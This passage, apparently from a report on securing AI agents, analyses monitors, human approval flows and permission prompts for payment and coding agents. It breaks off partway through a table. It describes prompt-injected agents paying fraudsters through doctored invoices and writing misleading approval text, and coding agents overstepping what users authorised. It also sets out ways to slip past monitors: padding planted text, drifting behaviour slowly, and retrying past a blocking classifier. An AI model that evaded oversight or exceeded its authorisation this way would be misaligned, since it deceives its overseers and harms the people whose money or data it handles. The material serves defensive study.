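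At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, one or two people could review every alert, if they stayed attentive even though eleven out of twelve were false. Whether automatic blocking is acceptable would depend on what the system blocks. If it holds a single payment for an hour, 100 wrong decisions in a million may be acceptable. Entra's policy blocks the whole agent. If 1,000 agents each performed 1,000 actions a day, and one alarm were enough for a block, false alarms would shut down roughly one agent in ten every day. At the 1% rate, they would shut down practically all of them.

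Risk levels are one way around this, since a company can block only at high risk and record the rest. But with a stricter threshold, the detector also misses more attacks. For half of all alerts to be real at the same 95% detection rate, it could raise no more than about one false alarm per 105,000 ordinary actions.

The calculation treats each action separately, but real systems can do better by grouping them. A hijacked agent may make 50 strange requests, which a security team can handle as one case. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* summarizes a March 2026 talk about Salesforce's agent platform, where monitoring reduced about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts that called for action, a workload a small team could manage. The summary calls this a signal-to-noise ratio of about 60,000 to 1, but the figure is just the number of prompts divided by the number of alerts.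 It shows that the system is selective, but doesn't show how many of the alerts were real or how many attacks it missed.

### What tests of hijack detectors leave out

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked agents in records of their tool calls. In test sets that also included normal sessions, attacks and anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the data. No evaluation varied that share, and six reported no test on data from a second source. A company will probably meet far fewer attacks, and its agents will use tools that the detector has never seen.

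Abbasi and colleagues therefore ran their own tests on two benchmarks, AgentDrift and AgentDojo. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic sessions in five fields, including email and banking. They took recorded runs by five commercial models from AgentDojo and kept 2,294 hijacked and 392 ordinary sessions. They trained several detectors on AgentDrift and, using only the training data, set each detector's alarm threshold at the level that caught 80% of attacks.

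They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that needs no training on these benchmarks. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set.

The ranking score in the table is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hijacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The precision column is based on the assumption that 2% of sessions are hijacked.

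| Detector | Ranking score on AgentDrift | Precision at 2% on AgentDrift | Ranking score on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and general behaviour | 0.879 | 7.6% | 0.473 |
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 23.8% | 0.513 |
| Words in the session | 0.999 | 100% (no false alarms in the test) | 0.520 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 7.3% | 0.930 |

For the first detector, 1,000 sessions with 20 attacks would produce about 203 alerts, of which 15 would be real. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, also depends on the other 980 sessions. It would rise to 11.7% if they were all ordinary and fall to 3.9% if they were all harmless sessions chosen to be hard to classify. At an attack rate of 0.1%, which is still 100 times the rate in the million-action example, precision would be 0.4%.

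To test how the detectors handle unfamiliar tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names from them. With all the names hidden, the sequence detector's ranking score fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A much simpler detector, which ignored tool names and used features such as session length, stayed at 0.830. The sequence detector had lost its lead by the time about half the names were hidden.

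Much of this damage occurred because the sequence detector had a special input for "unknown tool" that no training session had used, so its effect was close to arbitrary. Hiding some tool names at random during training kept the false-alarm rate at 7% or below, but the ranking score still fell to 0.794 when every name was hidden. The thresholds were harder to repair, and they also failed when a detector without any untrained inputs moved to a new field.

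The last column is the most discouraging for anyone hoping to buy a trained detector and use it as is. No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, although the same designs scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself. Some had apparently learned patterns in how the benchmark's creators wrote their data. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training sessions and under 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases, which a real attacker has no reason to use, appeared in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no ordinary ones.

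AlignmentCheck did transfer, perhaps because it compares the agent's actions with the user's request and doesn't depend on what attacks usually look like. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, most of its alerts would still be false. With Llama, it flagged 90% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 17.3% of ordinary ones, so only 9.6% of its alerts would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, that share rose to 32% on AgentDojo but was only 5.4% on AgentDrift. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the results there may overstate its accuracy.

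These figures don't measure Entra's accuracy. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on labelled attacks and scored finished sessions, while Entra compares an agent's sign-ins with that agent's own past. Their data were also partly synthetic, and no attacker was trying to adapt. Their practical lesson that a threshold needs checking on the company's own agents still applies to Entra. The company can use report-only mode to check for false alarms, but this won't reveal missed attacks unless the company also stages some.

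### Agents nobody registered, and their behavioural twins

Entra can build a baseline only for agents that have an Entra identity. Coverage is growing, and in September Microsoft began automatically giving identities to existing agents made with its Copilot Studio tool. But if Dana installed a coding agent on a work laptop without telling anyone, it would run with Dana's privileges and the employer would have no record of it.

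In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) asked whether a company can find such agents on Windows machines by their behaviour. An agent typically keeps a connection open to a language model and runs commands between replies. A natural rule would flag any script that has an encrypted web connection open and has started a command shell.

Their objection is that an ordinary program can do exactly the same. Take an agent that contacts a model and passes commands to a shell, and point the same script at a service that lists software packages. The result is a common automation script, which Canale and Soulis call the agent's behavioural twin. They write *β* for a program's behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, and *ι* for the identities involved, such as the names of the software and of the remote service. Programs *a* and *b* are twins when

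*β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*) and *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*)

Any detector *f* that uses only *β* must then give *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). It either flags both and raises a false alarm, or flags neither and misses the agent.

One detector looks for the combination of a known AI service and a shell. It draws on a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services, and also reads configuration files, lists of installed software and records of what has run. It was tested on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, each run five times. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every harmless workload, while the detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most of the runs.

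Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the test is too small to establish an accuracy rate. Many AI services share their internet addresses with unrelated sites, so the detector relies on the computer's temporary record of the site names it has looked up, which lasts one to five minutes. The detector caught an intermittently active agent in about one scan out of three. It also misses agents that run briefly between scans, reach a model through an undeclared relay, or run inside the Linux environment on a Windows machine. When it does find an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything.

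The twin argument is limited because Canale and Soulis tested only two simple rules, and they accept that a better one might detect the rhythm in which a model streams its replies. But the argument does apply to Dana's payments. Invoice-agent-7 reads an invoice, looks up a supplier and pays $4,800. With a doctored invoice, it takes the same steps at the same time of day and pays a fraudster $4,800. The two runs differ only in the account number, which a system that monitors sign-ins doesn't receive.

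### New tasks, slow drift and ordinary-looking harm

A baseline can only show that behaviour is unusual. If a company buys another business, its agent may suddenly need a new supplier database, and Entra could flag it for unfamiliar resource access. A model update could change how often every agent in the company signs in, all at once. Agents are particularly prone to such changes because people can give them new tasks in a sentence. If the company knows about a change in advance, it can warn whoever reviews the alerts, or give the new job to a new agent, which would start in Learning Mode with its behavioural alerts muted.

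A baseline that adapts to legitimate change can also adapt to an attacker. Suppose a monitoring system keeps a running average *b* of an agent's daily payments and updates it each evening from the day's total *x*:

new *b* = 0.9 × old *b* + 0.1 × *x*

A system might raise an alarm when an agent's total payments for a day exceed 1.5 times the average. (This formula is an illustration, not Entra's.) An attacker who sends 1.4 times the average every day never triggers the alarm, and the average rises by 4% a day, doubling in about 18 days. After 60 days the agent is paying out more than ten times its original amount. Comparing the agent with a fixed reference, such as its behaviour in the month after its last review, would reveal the gradual increase. It would also raise more false alarms as the business grew, so someone would have to renew the reference from time to time and carefully check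 what had changed.

Attackers may not need that much patience if they know what the detector measures. Abbasi and colleagues found that their behavioural detectors relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned to the agent, part of which an attacker writes. When they added 1,200 characters to the planted text, the share of attacks caught by the detector based on tool counts and behaviour fell from 77% to 3%, and the sequence detector caught none. Padding an invoice is easy, but they did not test whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

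An agent can still cause harm without departing from its usual behaviour. An agent that pays suppliers every day can pay the wrong one, and an agent that emails customer reports can send one to a competitor. A longer learning period wouldn't help, because it would give the monitoring system a more precise picture of the usual behaviour, which the harmful act resembles.

### Using baselines alongside fixed permissions

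Fixed permissions handle many of these cases better. A list of approved suppliers and a $5,000 limit work from the agent's first day because they need no history. A refusal may annoy Dana, but it follows from a rule rather than a statistical guess, so the base-rate arithmetic doesn't apply. Automatic blocking is therefore much easier to justify for a broken rule than for an unusual pattern. A fixed weekly budget also limits slow drift, because it stays the same even if an attacker gets the monitoring system to expect larger sums.

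Permissions have the opposite weakness. They have to allow for the busiest week of the year, so on most days they permit much more than the agent needs. Suppose a thief with the agent's key bribes someone at an approved supplier, then sends 40 payments of $4,900 to that and other approved suppliers at three in the morning. Without a total budget, every payment is within the rules. A check against the agent's baseline would flag the hour and the number of payments. It can also detect a stolen credential while the thief is still exploring the system, before any harmful request reaches a service that would check it.

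Permission limits and behavioural baselines also improve each other. An agent that may use only three services has a simpler pattern of behaviour than one with access to the whole company, so its baseline can be tighter and raise fewer false alarms. A history of what an agent has used can help its owner find permissions the agent doesn't need.

It seems sensible to match the response to the strength of the evidence. An employer could refuse any action outside an agent's permissions, and disable the agent once an administrator has confirmed a compromise. An unusual pattern alone would justify something easier to undo, such as limiting the agent to reading data, which *Agent-ZTA*'s split between granted and usable authority would allow. Entra's block on high-risk agents is cruder, because it denies the agent all new tokens and lets existing ones work until they expire.

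The employer would do better to hold the 40 night-time payments and ask a person about them. The payment system itself would need a control for this, because Entra decides whether to issue tokens and doesn't receive the details of individual payments. The person's approval would have to cover the specific payment being held.

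## How a verified person approves a single action

Suppose supplier-118 sends an invoice for $4,800 with a bank account it has never used before. The supplier may have changed banks, but fraudsters often fake such changes. Invoice-agent-7 orders the payment. The employer has never paid this account, so the bank holds the money until Dana decides. The bank then needs evidence that Dana, not the agent, made the decision, and that she made it about this payment.

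### A prompt on Dana's phone

Call centres have a similar problem. An employee wants a caller to prove who they are, but the caller shouldn't read out a password. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, set out a method for such cases, usually called CIBA. One program asks for access, and the person approves on a separate device, typically a phone. For Dana's payment, the agent takes the place of the call-centre employee. Its request, much simplified, looks like this:

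```
scope:             openid payments:create
login_hint:        dana
binding_message:   W4SCT
requested_expiry:  120
```

1. The agent authenticates itself to the bank's authorization server with its own credential and sends the request.
2. The server checks the request and immediately returns a request number, which is valid for a limited time.
3. The server sends a prompt to Dana's phone. Dana proves her identity there, perhaps with a fingerprint, and approves or refuses.
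4. Meanwhile the agent keeps asking the server for the result, by default at most once every five seconds. (In other versions the server notifies the agent or sends it the tokens directly.)
5. If Dana approves, the server issues an access token, and the request number stops working. If Dana refuses, the agent gets the error `access_denied`. If Dana is at lunch, it gets `expired_token`.

The agent can't answer the prompt unless it also controls the phone. The code W4SCT is meant to appear on both the phone and the screen where the request began, so the user can check that the prompt matches the request. If the agent is working in the background, Dana may have no second screen to compare the code with.

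Someone who knows Dana's login name might also try to flood her phone with prompts. CIBA has an optional defence, a secret user code that the requesting program must ask for each time and may not store. This suits a bank teller better than an unattended agent, which would have to ask Dana for the code before each approval request. Fernandez and colleagues would normally exempt programs that already have a secure session with the user from this requirement.

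A more serious problem is that, with the scope `payments:create`, Dana's approval of one payment could let the agent make several others. The request number works only once, but nothing in the basic flow limits the access token to one use. In Fernandez and colleagues' example, the access token lasts two minutes and comes with a refresh token, which a program can exchange for more access tokens. CIBA allows extra fields, so a bank could add the amount and the account. The OpenID Foundation also has a version of CIBA for financial services, intended for cases such as paying at a fuel station's terminal.

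### Why a click in the agent's window is not enough

If the agent had asked Dana to click a "Pay" button in its own chat window, Kasselman and colleagues would not accept the click as authorization. The bank can't see the button, so it would have only the agent's report that Dana clicked it, and a hijacked agent could report a click that never happened. Under their rule, the agent has to turn the click into a request to the authorization server, for example through CIBA, and the server makes the final decision.

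The click can still be useful. If Dana spots the strange account in the chat, the agent can drop the payment before her phone gets a prompt. But if she wants to go ahead, she has to confirm twice, and the second prompt may seem like a formality.

Kasselman and colleagues also acknowledge that CIBA "doesn't map well" to approvals in the middle of a task. CIBA is designed for programs that can determine when they need the user's approval, but in Dana's case the bank found the problem after the agent had sent the order. The payment service can't use CIBA to send the authorization server a description of what needs approval, so the agent has to interpret the bank's refusal and write the request itself, even though it may have caused the suspicious payment.

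The minutes of the June IETF meeting record some debate over whether these later approvals belong in the application instead. A bank could hold the payment and ask Dana in its own app, but if every service did this in its own way, an agent that uses 20 services would have to handle 20 ways of waiting for an answer.

### Letting the bank describe the payment

Three of the AIMS authors and McGuinness have proposed a way to fill this gap. In the design by Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, the payment service starts the process. As Lombardo puts it, the draft flips CIBA's arrangement. The bank would answer the agent's order with an error and a signed challenge like this one:

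```
iss:      payments.bank.example
aud:      auth.bank.example
txn:      payment-90417
details:  pay 4800 USD to supplier-118, account acct-60213
reason:   first payment to this account
act:      invoice-agent-7
exp:      10:47
```

1. The agent passes the challenge on, unchanged, to the client. In this draft, the client is the program that deals with the authorization server, and it could be an app on Dana's phone.
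2. The client checks the bank's signature. It may show Dana the details at this point, so that she can stop before the authorization server learns about the payment.
3. The authorization server checks the challenge, works out who has to approve it and asks that person.
4. After approval, the server issues a short-lived access token that contains the transaction number and the approved details.
5. The agent sends the order again with the new token, and the bank compares the two.

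The server may narrow the details but not widen them. The bank should therefore pay only if

*txn* in the token = *txn* in the challenge

order ⊆ approved details ⊆ details in the challenge

If the agent changes the account number between the two attempts, the order no longer falls within the approved details. If the bank checks the `act` field, another agent can't use the approval.

The authorization server can send the request to a manager or the data's owner instead of Dana, under the organisation's rules. This may well be better for a supplier's new bank account, since whoever asked for the payment usually wants it to go through. ChainIT's protocol similarly sends changed accounts to a person with independent authority.

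The bank may send a challenge only if the agent has announced that it can handle one or the bank knows this another way. A hijacked agent could withhold that announcement, but it would gain little because the bank can still refuse the payment.

In the basic design, the authorization server signs the token, not Dana. The signature proves to the bank that the server accepted an approval, but the bank has to trust the server about how it obtained that approval. The token could look the same whether the server required a fingerprint or accepted any tap on a notification.

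### What a touch, a face or a fingerprint proves

Passkeys rely on WebAuthn, a web standard whose third version became an official World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) recommendation in August. The standard, *Web Authentication*, distinguishes several claims that people tend to combine when they say "Dana approved it". In *What proof of human presence must mean*, Gervais adds liveness and intent, and argues that each claim needs separate evidence.

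| Claim | Typical evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody was at the device | A touch on a security key | Who touched it |
| An enrolled user unlocked it | A PIN, password, fingerprint or face | Whether several people can unlock it |
| A living person was at the sensor | A liveness check during capture | Whether that person was Dana |
| The person meant to authenticate | A deliberate act, such as tapping a button | What the person thought it was for |
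| The person agreed to this payment | A confirmation tied to the details on the screen | Whether the person read and understood them |

A touch, which W3C calls a test of user presence, produces only a yes or a no. User verification is stronger, but it doesn't identify the person to the bank. If the same passkey produces two verified signatures, the bank can infer that the same user made both. W3C warns that "the same user" might be two people, because a couple may share a PIN or enrol both their fingerprints on one phone. In a company, three clerks might be able to unlock the same tablet in the accounts office.

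A bank should also be careful with a newly registered passkey, because the bank has no established reason to trust its first report that it has verified the user. W3C tells services not to count this verification as a separate authentication factor until the user has confirmed it with another factor of similar strength. Otherwise, a thief who registered a phone under Dana's name could approve payments with the thief's own fingerprint.

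Biometrics cause a different problem with intent, because a phone's front camera can recognise Dana while she is just reading a message. Gervais cites *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US standard also known as NIST SP 800-63B-4, which requires an explicit act, such as tapping a button, for this kind of face match. The tap shows that Dana meant to authenticate, but it doesn't show what she meant to approve, since she may have thought she was signing in to check a balance.

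W3C defines user consent as agreeing with what one is being asked, which includes reading and understanding the prompt. No sensor measures consent in this sense, so a system can at most show the right details, record a deliberate response to them and ensure that the response triggers nothing beyond what was shown.

According to Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Oracle's plans of 28 October would allow sensitive operations by agents to require biometric verification by an authorized employee. The verification would be good evidence about the employee, but whether it would also be evidence about the operation depends on what the employee sees and what the software checks afterwards. Tsipursky mentions an emerging Human Approval and Presence Specification that is meant to connect proof of a live person with approval of a particular action.

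### Tying the approval to an amount and an account

IETF's *Authorization use cases* (2026) distinguishes authority granted in advance, such as permission to book parks, from evidence of consent to one action, such as a record that the user approved booking Sunnyvale Park for $25 on a certain date. Dana's OAuth token gives the agent authority in advance, but the bank is now asking for evidence that Dana consented to this specific action.

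European banks already have to collect something similar. Gervais cites Article 5 of the rules on customer authentication under PSD2, the EU's second payment services directive. For the remote electronic payments it covers, the payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. In the notation of the first section, one way to build such a code is

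*code* = Sign(key, amount, payee)

Dana's case shows why the choice of fields matters. The supplier's name and the amount are the same as last month, and only the account number has changed. A code that covered only the amount and the name supplier-118 would be equally valid for the old account and the fraudster's. Rosomakho and colleagues' example has this weakness, because it describes a payment of £5,000 to "Example Ltd" and gives the payer's account but not the recipient's. The example is only an illustration, and the draft leaves such fields to the application, but a bank that copied it would omit the recipient's account number, which is the detail Dana has to judge.

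Someone also has to decide which later changes void an approval. Tsipursky would void it after a material change to the supplier, destination, total or payment instructions. In his example, an employee approves an order for machinery, and the agent then finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping address. Software can't judge whether a change is "material" without a list of fields to check. The strictest rule is to hash the whole order and void the approval if anything changes, but then Dana would get another prompt even for a spelling correction in the payment reference. Gervais would allow changes that the original approval explicitly covered. If Dana had approved "up to $4,800", the agent could still pay $4,750 after a discount.

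The record should show which kind of approval the bank had. Last month's payment to the old account may have gone through under a standing rule, while this one needed a new decision. Both kinds of approval are legitimate, but Gervais warns against labelling both "human-approved", because an investigator would then look for a decision on last month's payment that nobody made. Tsipursky would also keep the version of the transaction that the person saw. The bank can do this without storing an image of Dana's face or fingerprint, since WebAuthn lets the device check them locally.

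### How long an approval lasts

An approval that stays valid for hours is nearly a standing permission. Rosomakho and colleagues require a limited lifetime but don't fix its length. In their example, the challenge expires after five minutes and the resulting token after two. They also recommend that services accept the token only once when the action has serious consequences or when repeating it would do further harm, both of which are true of a payment.

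As with Zhu and Wang's budgets, a lost reply can still lead to a double payment. When the agent tries again and the bank rejects the used token, the agent may ask Dana for a new approval, and she may agree, assuming the first attempt failed. The bank can avoid this by looking up the transaction number and returning the original result instead of just refusing.

Short time limits, such as a five-minute countdown, also encourage Dana to skip the check she most needs to make, which is whether acct-60213 belongs to the supplier. The bank can prove that this is the account she approved, but not who owns it. To find out, Dana should phone the supplier on a number from the employer's own records, not the one on the invoice, and the right person may not call back until tomorrow. It would be better for her to refuse, make the call and have the agent order the payment again, which would produce a fresh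 challenge. The approval screen should make clear that refusing today doesn't cancel the invoice.

### When the agent writes the approval text

A hijacked agent doesn't need to forge Dana's approval if it can choose the words she approves. It might write:

> Approve $4,800 for our regular supplier's overdue invoice. Bank details already checked.

The agent may not even be lying in any ordinary sense, since the doctored invoice could have contained that assurance and the model could have repeated it. A screen built from the payment order would look quite different:

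```
Pay:               $4,800.00
To:                supplier-118
Account:           acct-60213   NEW, never paid before
Previous account:  acct-11802
Requested by:      invoice-agent-7
```

CIBA is exposed to this trick because the program that makes the request supplies the binding message. Fernandez and colleagues intended the message to be a short code, and the server can reject unacceptable messages. But if a bank used the field to describe the payment, the agent would write the prompt Dana sees.

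Rosomakho and colleagues don't allow the agent to alter or summarise the challenge, and they treat any description the agent adds as advisory. Gervais likewise wants the important details on the screen to come from the same structured data that the service will enforce. The agent may explain why it recommends the payment, but it can't change the destination without triggering a new decision.

W3C's Secure Payment Confirmation, which is still a draft, applies this idea to online shopping. The browser displays the payment details, and the bank checks that the signed data matches the transaction it expects. Gervais notes that the specification covers the case of a dishonest merchant who gives the bank one amount and the browser another. The bank can detect the mismatch by comparing the two. A signature made in an arbitrary app offers less protection, because it doesn't prove that the app showed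 the user what was being signed.

Text taken from the order can still be false. If the agent supplied both the name supplier-118 and the account number, the bank might sign a challenge that pairs the real supplier's name with a fraudster's account. The account number does show where the money will go, but the name is reliable only if the bank has checked who owns the account. The warning that the account is new comes from the bank's own payment history, which the invoice can't affect, so it should probably be the most prominent item on the screen.

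Dana may also have read the agent's reassurance in the chat a minute earlier. Tsipursky suggests that the screen should let people ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority, as well as refuse. Here, a button that sends the request to whoever maintains the supplier records would be more useful than a longer warning.

### Whether people notice a changed request

All of this assumes that Dana looks at the screen, but people have approved sign-in prompts without checking them. One common method showed a code on two devices and asked the user to approve if the codes matched. In a comment on NIST's draft guidelines, Carpenter (2024) quotes NIST as no longer accepting this method because people were approving without comparing the codes. In "authentication fatigue" attacks, an attacker sends repeated requests until the user approves one to make them stop. The final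 guidelines also exclude the code-matching method, according to Gervais.

CIBA's binding message depends on the same comparison. The flow doesn't have to rely on it, since the bank can choose a stronger way for Dana to authenticate, such as a passkey on her phone. A passkey would make it harder for someone else to answer the prompt, but Dana would be no more likely to notice an unfamiliar account number. An account number is also harder to judge than a pair of codes, unless the screen shows the old number beside it.

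Tsipursky proposes testing this with a simulation in which an agent presents a convincing purchase request and then quietly alters one of its terms. The company would measure whether employees noticed, whether the system voided the first approval, and whether the executed transaction matched the approved version. Gervais would also try an approval that had expired, one that had already been used, and one issued for a different service.

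These tests need different standards. The software should reject every altered or repeated order, and a single failure is a bug. Employees will miss some changes however well the company trains them, so their test measures how often they do, and the company has to decide what it can safely leave to them. If a third of clerks overlooked a new account number, for example, it would be unwise to make one clerk's approval the only safeguard on a large payment.

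The rate is also likely to get worse as prompts become routine. Gervais would require fresh confirmation only for actions that are hard to reverse, send money or data outside the organisation, or widen the agent's own permissions. The rest would proceed under existing rules. Dana would still get a phone prompt for a first payment to an unknown account, but not for the monthly payment to the old one.

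## When coding agents stop to ask permission

Most published evidence on how people answer an agent's permission requests comes from coding agents, which change files and run commands on a developer's computer. A developer may get dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, far more than Dana would get for unusual payments. Much of the data comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and has a commercial interest in developers letting it run on its own.

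### Six ways to run Claude Code

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes, which differ in what the agent may do without asking:

| Mode | What the agent does without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files |
| Accept edits | Also edits project files and runs common file commands |
| Plan | Explores the project and proposes a plan, but edits nothing until the user approves it |
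| Auto | Whatever the user's rules or a classifier allow |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance, refusing the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

Users can also write rules that allow a particular command, forbid it or always require a prompt. A narrow rule, such as one that lets the agent run the project's tests, avoids prompts at little risk. A rule that allows any Python script permits almost anything, because the agent can write the script. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules like the Python one.

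Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default on several plans in August. It is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The classifier is a second language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. With some exceptions, auto mode works like this:

1. If one of the user's rules matches the action, the rule decides. Auto mode ignores allow rules as broad as the Python one.
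2. The agent may read files and edit the project without further checks. Developers can usually undo such edits with version control.
3. The classifier judges everything else.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way to do the job.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. A hijacked agent therefore can't use explanations to influence the classifier's decision, much as Rosomakho and colleagues keep an agent from rewriting the bank's description of a payment. The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

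Claude Code's auto mode pauses after its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the user gets prompts again. Approving the prompted action restarts auto mode. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run at the limit because nobody was there to answer a prompt. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent can now keep working without the blocked action. This helps if the classifier was wrong, but it also gives a hijacked agent more attempts to get past the classifier.

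### How developers answer

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. But a developer may reject a plan because it is poor engineering, so the gap between that 39% and the 3% of permission prompts not approved doesn't measure lost attention either. It may matter more that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

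Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, that share exceeded 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

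Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who reached 750 sessions in about five months are unusually heavy users and may take on harder tasks. The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with security. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical context (32%), or because it was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Stepping in is too late once the agent has sent an email.

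Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that when deciding whether to let an agent act, people consider the action's risk and scope, whether it fits the task, how well they know the agent and where it is running. The researchers warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may be a sign of fatigue. A tool that stopped asking after 50 quick approvals could be learning from the user's least careful decisions.

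Permission prompts often give users too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that showed a command without its effects contributed to 31. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. The sample includes only reports of mishandled files, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to mishandling. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common type of prompt, a raw command on one line, also gives users the least information. Plans and previews of edits are easier to judge, which may be another reason users reject plans more often.

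### Why frequent prompts weaken review

Suppose a developer gets 200 prompts a day, spends 10 seconds on each, and one prompt in 2,000 is harmful. Then

review time = 200 × 10 seconds ≈ 33 minutes a day

time between harmful prompts = 2,000 / 200 = 10 working days

The developer spends about five and a half hours approving harmless commands for each harmful one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats attention as a limited resource. It compares two hypothetical guards, one that asks for permission five times and one that asks hundreds of times, and argues that the second can be less safe because the reviewer is approving requests by reflex when the dangerous one arrives.

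Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task in an artificial environment. Partway through, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 5%, the developer in the example would catch one harmful command every 200 working days, after about 111 hours of reviewing prompts.

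The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers working on a real database might do better. But only 17% of testers caught the command even early on. This is in some ways more worrying than the decline, because it suggests that fewer prompts alone would not fix the problem.

An experiment outside software suggests the same thing. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, taking about eight seconds each. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The first group blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and the second blocked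 53.9%, so removing prompts for harmless actions did not help people block more of the overreaching ones.

Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, and going beyond a request isn't always harmful. In the first group, 30 of 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport, which some may have found helpful. People in a third group wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could have decided these questions in advance, but they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. This is a problem for proposals, such as South's, to replace repeated prompts with policies that people approve in advance, because people may write policies that still prompt them.

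### What the classifier misses

Anthropic has published several error rates for auto mode, all from different data:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorized | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the tester study | Missed 11% |
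| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 12%, then 7% after improvements |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an agent that oversteps while trying to complete its task, but it comes from only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The figure also dates from March, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since.

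In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. The overwriting is related to the request, but the user never approved it. Under the current documentation, users have to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch the agent will overwrite, and an approval normally covers one action.

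Prohibitions are less reliable. If a user types "don't push", the classifier enforces it by rereading the conversation. When Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, that message can disappear, which removes the restriction. A written rule that forbids the command isn't lost this way.

In the tester study, the classifier blocked 800 commands that human reviewers had approved, and the reviewers blocked six that the classifier had allowed. Adding the reviewers to the classifier would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

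Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users choose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with 72 prompt injection scenarios, repeating each ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The comparison is weak evidence of the quality of Claude's classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even in bypass mode. Auto-review appears to have made a large difference for Codex, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded without it. The test used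 July versions, and OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

### When an agent should stop and ask

A system that doesn't ask about everything needs rules for choosing what to ask about. Here are five possible rules, with an example of each from coding and from Dana's work:

| Ask when | In coding | For Dana | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
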